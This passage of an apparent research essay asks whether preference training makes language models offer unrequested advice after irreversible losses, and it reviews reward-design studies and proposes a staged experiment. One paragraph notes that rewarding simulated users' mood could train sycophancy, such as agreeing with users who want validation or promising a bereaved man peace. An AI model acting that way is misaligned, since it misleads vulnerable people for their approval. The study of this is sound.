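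The chat format could also matter. A friend can wait until next week to mention a support group, but an assistant may never get a second message, so it might put all its suggestions into one reply. If so, it would probably offer fewer steps when there are signs that the conversation will continue.

The therapy simulations offer some evidence against this explanation. GPT-4 offered problem-solving more often in full conversations than when it wrote a single reply, although the clients also differed. In the full conversations, it started planning 2.6 turns earlier than the average human therapist and waited one turn longer before normalising the client's feelings. Still, a model that learned from ratings of single replies might write every reply as if the conversation ended there. The single-reply format would then be part of how preference training causes the habit.

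People who write to an assistant about a loss may want advice. The bereaved people whom Lehman and colleagues surveyed were describing help from others around them, and someone who only wants company may call a friend instead of opening a chatbot. If most users want steps, raters are right to choose answers that include them, and preference training has taught the model what users want. In that case, bereaved recipients should choose answers with steps about as often as observers do.

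### Comparisons between training stages

Researchers can find out when a habit appears by giving the same messages to versions of one model saved after each stage of training. Ariel and Laban did this with OLMo-2 and found that unrequested problem-solving fell, which is evidence against preference training as the source of the habit, at least in that model. Other comparisons between stages measure things less similar to advice.

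*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) examines grounding acts, the moves speakers make to establish that they understand each other. After supervised fine-tuning, the tested model had a base rate of 16.73% for acknowledgement and 2.24% for asking for clarification. Preference training lowered the rate of grounding acts, and the model's choices about when to use them matched people's less closely. Both direct preference optimisation and PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, had these effects.

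This result gives the conjecture some support, because a model that doesn't check what someone means may be quicker to suggest something. In one error from the study, the GPT model responded as if the meaning were clear, whereas a person restated their understanding as a question before making suggestions. However, the study dates from 2023, and it defines acknowledgement as signalling understanding, which requires much less than naming what someone has lost.

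*Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (Zhang and Ive, 2025) compared three versions of GPT-2, a very small and old model: the original, one trained on example dialogues, and one trained on example dialogues and then with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o-mini rated 100 samples from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Original | After example dialogues | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
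| Active understanding | 1.03 | 1.57 | 1.67 |
| Practical helpfulness | 1.02 | 1.48 | 1.49 |
| Professional appropriateness | 1.10 | 1.91 | 1.95 |
| Emotional validation | 1.06 | 1.53 | 1.64 |

Most of the improvement came from the example dialogues. Reinforcement learning then raised validation slightly and left practical helpfulness almost unchanged. The scores were very low throughout, although Zhang and Ive thought the judge had marked around 20 samples too harshly.

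The final version often asked a question instead of giving advice. To a user who couldn't stop thinking about a grandmother who had died, it replied, "And you wanna tell me what you wanna do for her?" Counting only advice would classify this reply as restrained, even though it asks what the user wants to do for someone who is dead. The habit of asking questions may also have come from imitating the example dialogues, which were adapted from *In Treatment*, a television series in which actors play therapists and patients.

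Two comparisons from 2026 use newer models. In one, *LLUMI*, a seven-billion-parameter model improved modestly when its training included additional human preferences. It scored 4.41 for empathy and 4.06 for connection, slightly above the GPT model used for comparison. Neither score measures how much advice it gave.

*Aligning with Lived Experience* (2026) compares three small models before training on mental health support, after training on example answers, and after both that training and direct preference optimisation. It groups the results by the kind of coping in each Reddit post, such as problem-focused or emotion-focused. This is useful because training could improve replies to people with a practical problem while making replies to people in mourning worse. But the paper measures how well a reply's strategy and tone fit, and a better fit could mean more advice or less. At least two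 of the starting models had already had instruction training, so the comparison can't show where their existing habits came from.

None of these comparisons counts the advice in replies to irreversible losses after every training stage. They also can't show whether new data or a new training method caused a change, since each stage introduces both.

### Rewarding a simulated user's mood

Researchers get better evidence of cause and effect by changing the reward on purpose. If a model's behaviour changes when they train it on a reward they designed, they know that the training caused the change.

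*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for how a simulated user felt. The training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and used DeepSeek-V3 to play people with a personality, a problem and a hidden aim. After each reply, the simulated user updated an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward for the conversation was the final score divided by 100, with no points for giving or withholding advice. Conversations could last ten turns, so a reply that drew the user out could raise the score later.

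The researchers scored the model's style from −5 (solutions) to +5 (empathy). The model began clearly on the solution side. Two versions that wrote out their reasoning before each reply ended at +4.08 and +3.92, and one of them also switched from bullet points to ordinary prose.

A separate count of support strategies makes it harder to read this as a solution-oriented model becoming an empathetic one. The figure for deep empathy rose from 0.8 to 6.53 in one version, while the figure for advice stayed below 1.1 in every run. Wang and colleagues describe these figures as proportions of turns, though they look more like uses per conversation. Either way, advice was infrequent from the start and did not clearly fall.

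One reason may be that the count included only advice specific to the user's situation, so it could have missed generic suggestions. The training prompt also described the model as chatting with a friend and being good at making that friend feel better, which could have discouraged advice before any training.

Early in training, the model's advice lowered the simulated user's emotion score by about four points, but in one of the versions that reasoned before replying, advice later raised the score. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the model had learned when and how to advise. A version that replied without reasoning improved most in "solution crafting", the ability to offer practical, personalised suggestions. The same reward could therefore strengthen empathy in one version and practical help in another.

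### Rewarding the right strategy at the right time

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, used a reward that takes timing into account. An automated judge scores each reply for empathy, information quality, naturalness and strategy, and a formula combines the scores:

reward = (0.1 × empathy + 0.1 × information + 0.1 × naturalness + 0.2 × strategy) / 2.5

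Each score can reach 5, so the highest possible reward is 1. The information rubric gives top marks to specific guidance such as concrete next steps, which would favour answer A. The strategy rubric, which has twice the weight, gives low marks to a move that comes too early. Scoring 1 instead of 5 for information would lower the reward by 0.16, as would scoring 3 instead of 5 for strategy. A judge who thought answer A premature could therefore prefer answer B despite its lack of information.

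The method also simulates how a conversation might continue after each choice of strategy, averages the rewards from up to three later turns, and uses the result to train the earlier choice. Training can then reward a question for the good conversation that follows it, which is impossible when raters see only one reply.

The trained model tended to explore the person's situation first and suggest action later, much as human supporters did in the reference dialogues. That pattern alone doesn't show that the reward delayed the advice, since the model might have followed a similar order before training. The simulation also limited the supporter to 25 words per reply, which left little room for a list of five steps whatever the reward.

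Zhou and colleagues designed a reward that depends on matching human supporters. The model wrote ten replies at the same point in a conversation, and part of the reward was the share that used the human supporter's strategy. Another part rewarded consistency if at least one reply matched, and variety if none did. A penalty kept the model close to its starting version, as in ordinary preference training.

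The table shows strategy bias for Qwen2.5-7B on ESConv, a collection of conversations in which crowdworkers played help-seekers and helpers. Strategy bias is how far a model over-relies on certain kinds of support.

| Version | Strategy bias (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 2.22 |
| Two examples in the prompt, no extra training | 1.19 |
| After training on example conversations | 1.79 |
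| After reinforcement learning with a standard reward | 1.73 |
| After reinforcement learning with the new reward | 1.12 |

The new reward clearly reduced the bias compared with the standard one. But putting two examples in the prompt reduced it almost as much as the training procedure did, though with the examples the model chose the right strategy much less often. Zhou and colleagues don't report advice separately, so the model could have made either fewer or more suggestions as its bias fell. A model trained to match human supporters would also give more advice if those supporters gave more.

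Zhang and Ive rewarded GPT-2 for five things, with these weights:

reward = 1.1 × text quality + 1.2 × suitable emotion + 1.1 × relevance + 0.7 × empathy + 0.7 × positive sentiment

The reward has no term for suggestions. It does have one for positive sentiment, but the model mostly adopted the neutral emotion of the therapists in its training dialogues. The content of those dialogues may therefore have mattered more than the modest reward for sounding positive.

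### Why a successful correction does not identify the cause

These experiments show that rewards can change how a model supports people, but they don't show that ordinary preference training created the habit of offering solutions. A reward for empathy could make a model less solution-oriented whether the habit came from forum posts, example answers or earlier preference training.

The Qwen model in RLVER already favoured solutions and had been through several kinds of training, any of which could have been responsible. To show that preference training creates this tendency, researchers would have to start with a model that rarely offers solutions, train it on ordinary preference data and see whether the tendency appears.

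The rewards also differed from ordinary preference data. They came from simulated users, automated judges, formulas and matches with human dialogues, and they concerned only emotional support. A reward designed for conversations with distressed people could reduce advice even if ratings of answers to practical questions had never increased it.

### Costs of changing the reward

Some of these rewards had side effects. When a user wrote, "My ex keeps texting me, and I don't know how to respond", the GPT-2 model sometimes replied, "So you're not sure how to respond?" Zhang and Ive suspect that they gave too much weight to relevance, which their formula measures by how similar a reply is to the user's message. The reply avoids unrequested advice, but it also doesn't offer the help that the user seems to want. A similar reply would not help a bereaved person who has to give the undertaker an answer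 by noon.

RLVER's results also depended on how receptive the simulated users were. Wang and colleagues tried a more guarded user, who accepted 33.1% of the model's strategies instead of 52.4%. The version that reasoned first still became better at empathy, but it became worse at offering solutions. The researchers think this happened because most conversations never reached a point where suggestions were appropriate. A model trained only with users who aren't ready for advice may not learn how to help people who want it.

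Rewarding a model for improving a user's mood could also encourage sycophancy. In 66 of RLVER's 500 training scenarios, the simulated user believed they were not at fault and wanted the model to agree. A model can raise such a user's score by agreeing, whether or not they are right. If a simulated version of the bereaved man felt better after reading that he would find peace, training would reward that promise. Bias substitution could have the same result.

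At least one reward avoided these drawbacks. Five annotators with counselling training or experience compared replies from the affective-flow model and GPT-4o in 100 dialogues, using guidelines that discouraged premature advice. They preferred the affective-flow model's suggestions 49.2% of the time and GPT-4o's 15.3% of the time. So a model trained to respect timing can still give suggestions that people consider useful.

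### An experiment that could decide between the causes

A decisive experiment would be feasible with a small open model family that has published versions from every training stage, such as OLMo-2. Bereaved volunteers would first write the message they might send to an assistant about their loss. They would need to be free to stop at any time and have a trained person to talk to. For each message, the researchers would write a matching version in which the damage could still be repaired. In the matching version of the man's message, his father would be alive, but the two would still not be speaking.

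Each message would get two prepared answers, one with steps towards repairing the loss and one that only acknowledged it. The answers would be the same length, and separate raters would check that they seemed equally warm. Neither would promise peace, because if the answer with steps did, a preference for it could be a preference for reassurance.

The volunteers would choose between the two answers to their own message immediately and again a month later. Observers would judge the same pairs and the twins. Half of them would choose the more helpful answer and half would choose the one that would make the person feel more heard, since the wording of the question may change the choice. With around 400 independent choices in a group, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. Several choices about the same message would provide less information than the same number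 of independent choices, so the study would need many different messages.

The next step would be to score the prepared answers. A model trained by direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but researchers can work out its implied preference by rearranging the earlier formula for the best possible assistant:

score(A) − score(B) = b × [log(new probability of A / old probability of A) − log(new probability of B / old probability of B)]

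The old probabilities come from the reference model, and b is the strength of the penalty. If training doubled the probability of answer A and halved the probability of answer B, the gap would favour A by b × log 4, or about 1.39b.

Every version of the model would also write its own replies to all the messages, using the same prompt, since a prompt alone can change a model's strategies. In one condition, the model would also be told that the person could write again the next day. Judges who didn't know which version wrote each reply would separately count steps towards repairing the loss, help with practical tasks, referrals and acknowledgements.

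The last part would test causation directly. Researchers would run preference training twice, each time starting from the version trained on example answers. One run would use the original pairs. The other would use the same number of pairs, selected so that the answer with more steps won exactly half the time.

| Result | Cause it would favour |
|---|---|
| The pretrained model already offers steps after most losses, and later stages change little | Advice in pretraining text |
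| Steps become much more common after training on example answers, then level off | Example answers, possibly written by a model with the same habit |
| Only referrals increase, mainly after signs of danger | Safety rules |
| Steps become less common when the person can write again | The single-turn format |
| Bereaved recipients choose steps as often as observers do, including a month later | Users who want advice |
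| Observers choose steps after a loss, the scores agree, and only the original pairs make steps more common | Preference training that reflects raters' choices |
| Observers choose acknowledgement after a loss, the scores favour steps, and only the original pairs make steps more common | Preference training that overgeneralises from other messages |
| Both sets of pairs make steps equally more common | Some other feature of preference training, such as a preference for detail |
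| Steps become less common after preference training on the original pairs | A cause other than preference training |

Several of these results could occur together. A model might learn to give advice from forum posts and then give it more often after preference training. The size of the change at each stage would then show how much that stage had contributed.

Comparing answers to the twin prompts would help distinguish a bad habit from good judgement. If preference training made practical steps more common only when the father was alive, the model would have learned to give advice where it could help. The comparison would also show whether correcting the habit with the balanced pairs made the model less willing to help someone who could still ring his father.
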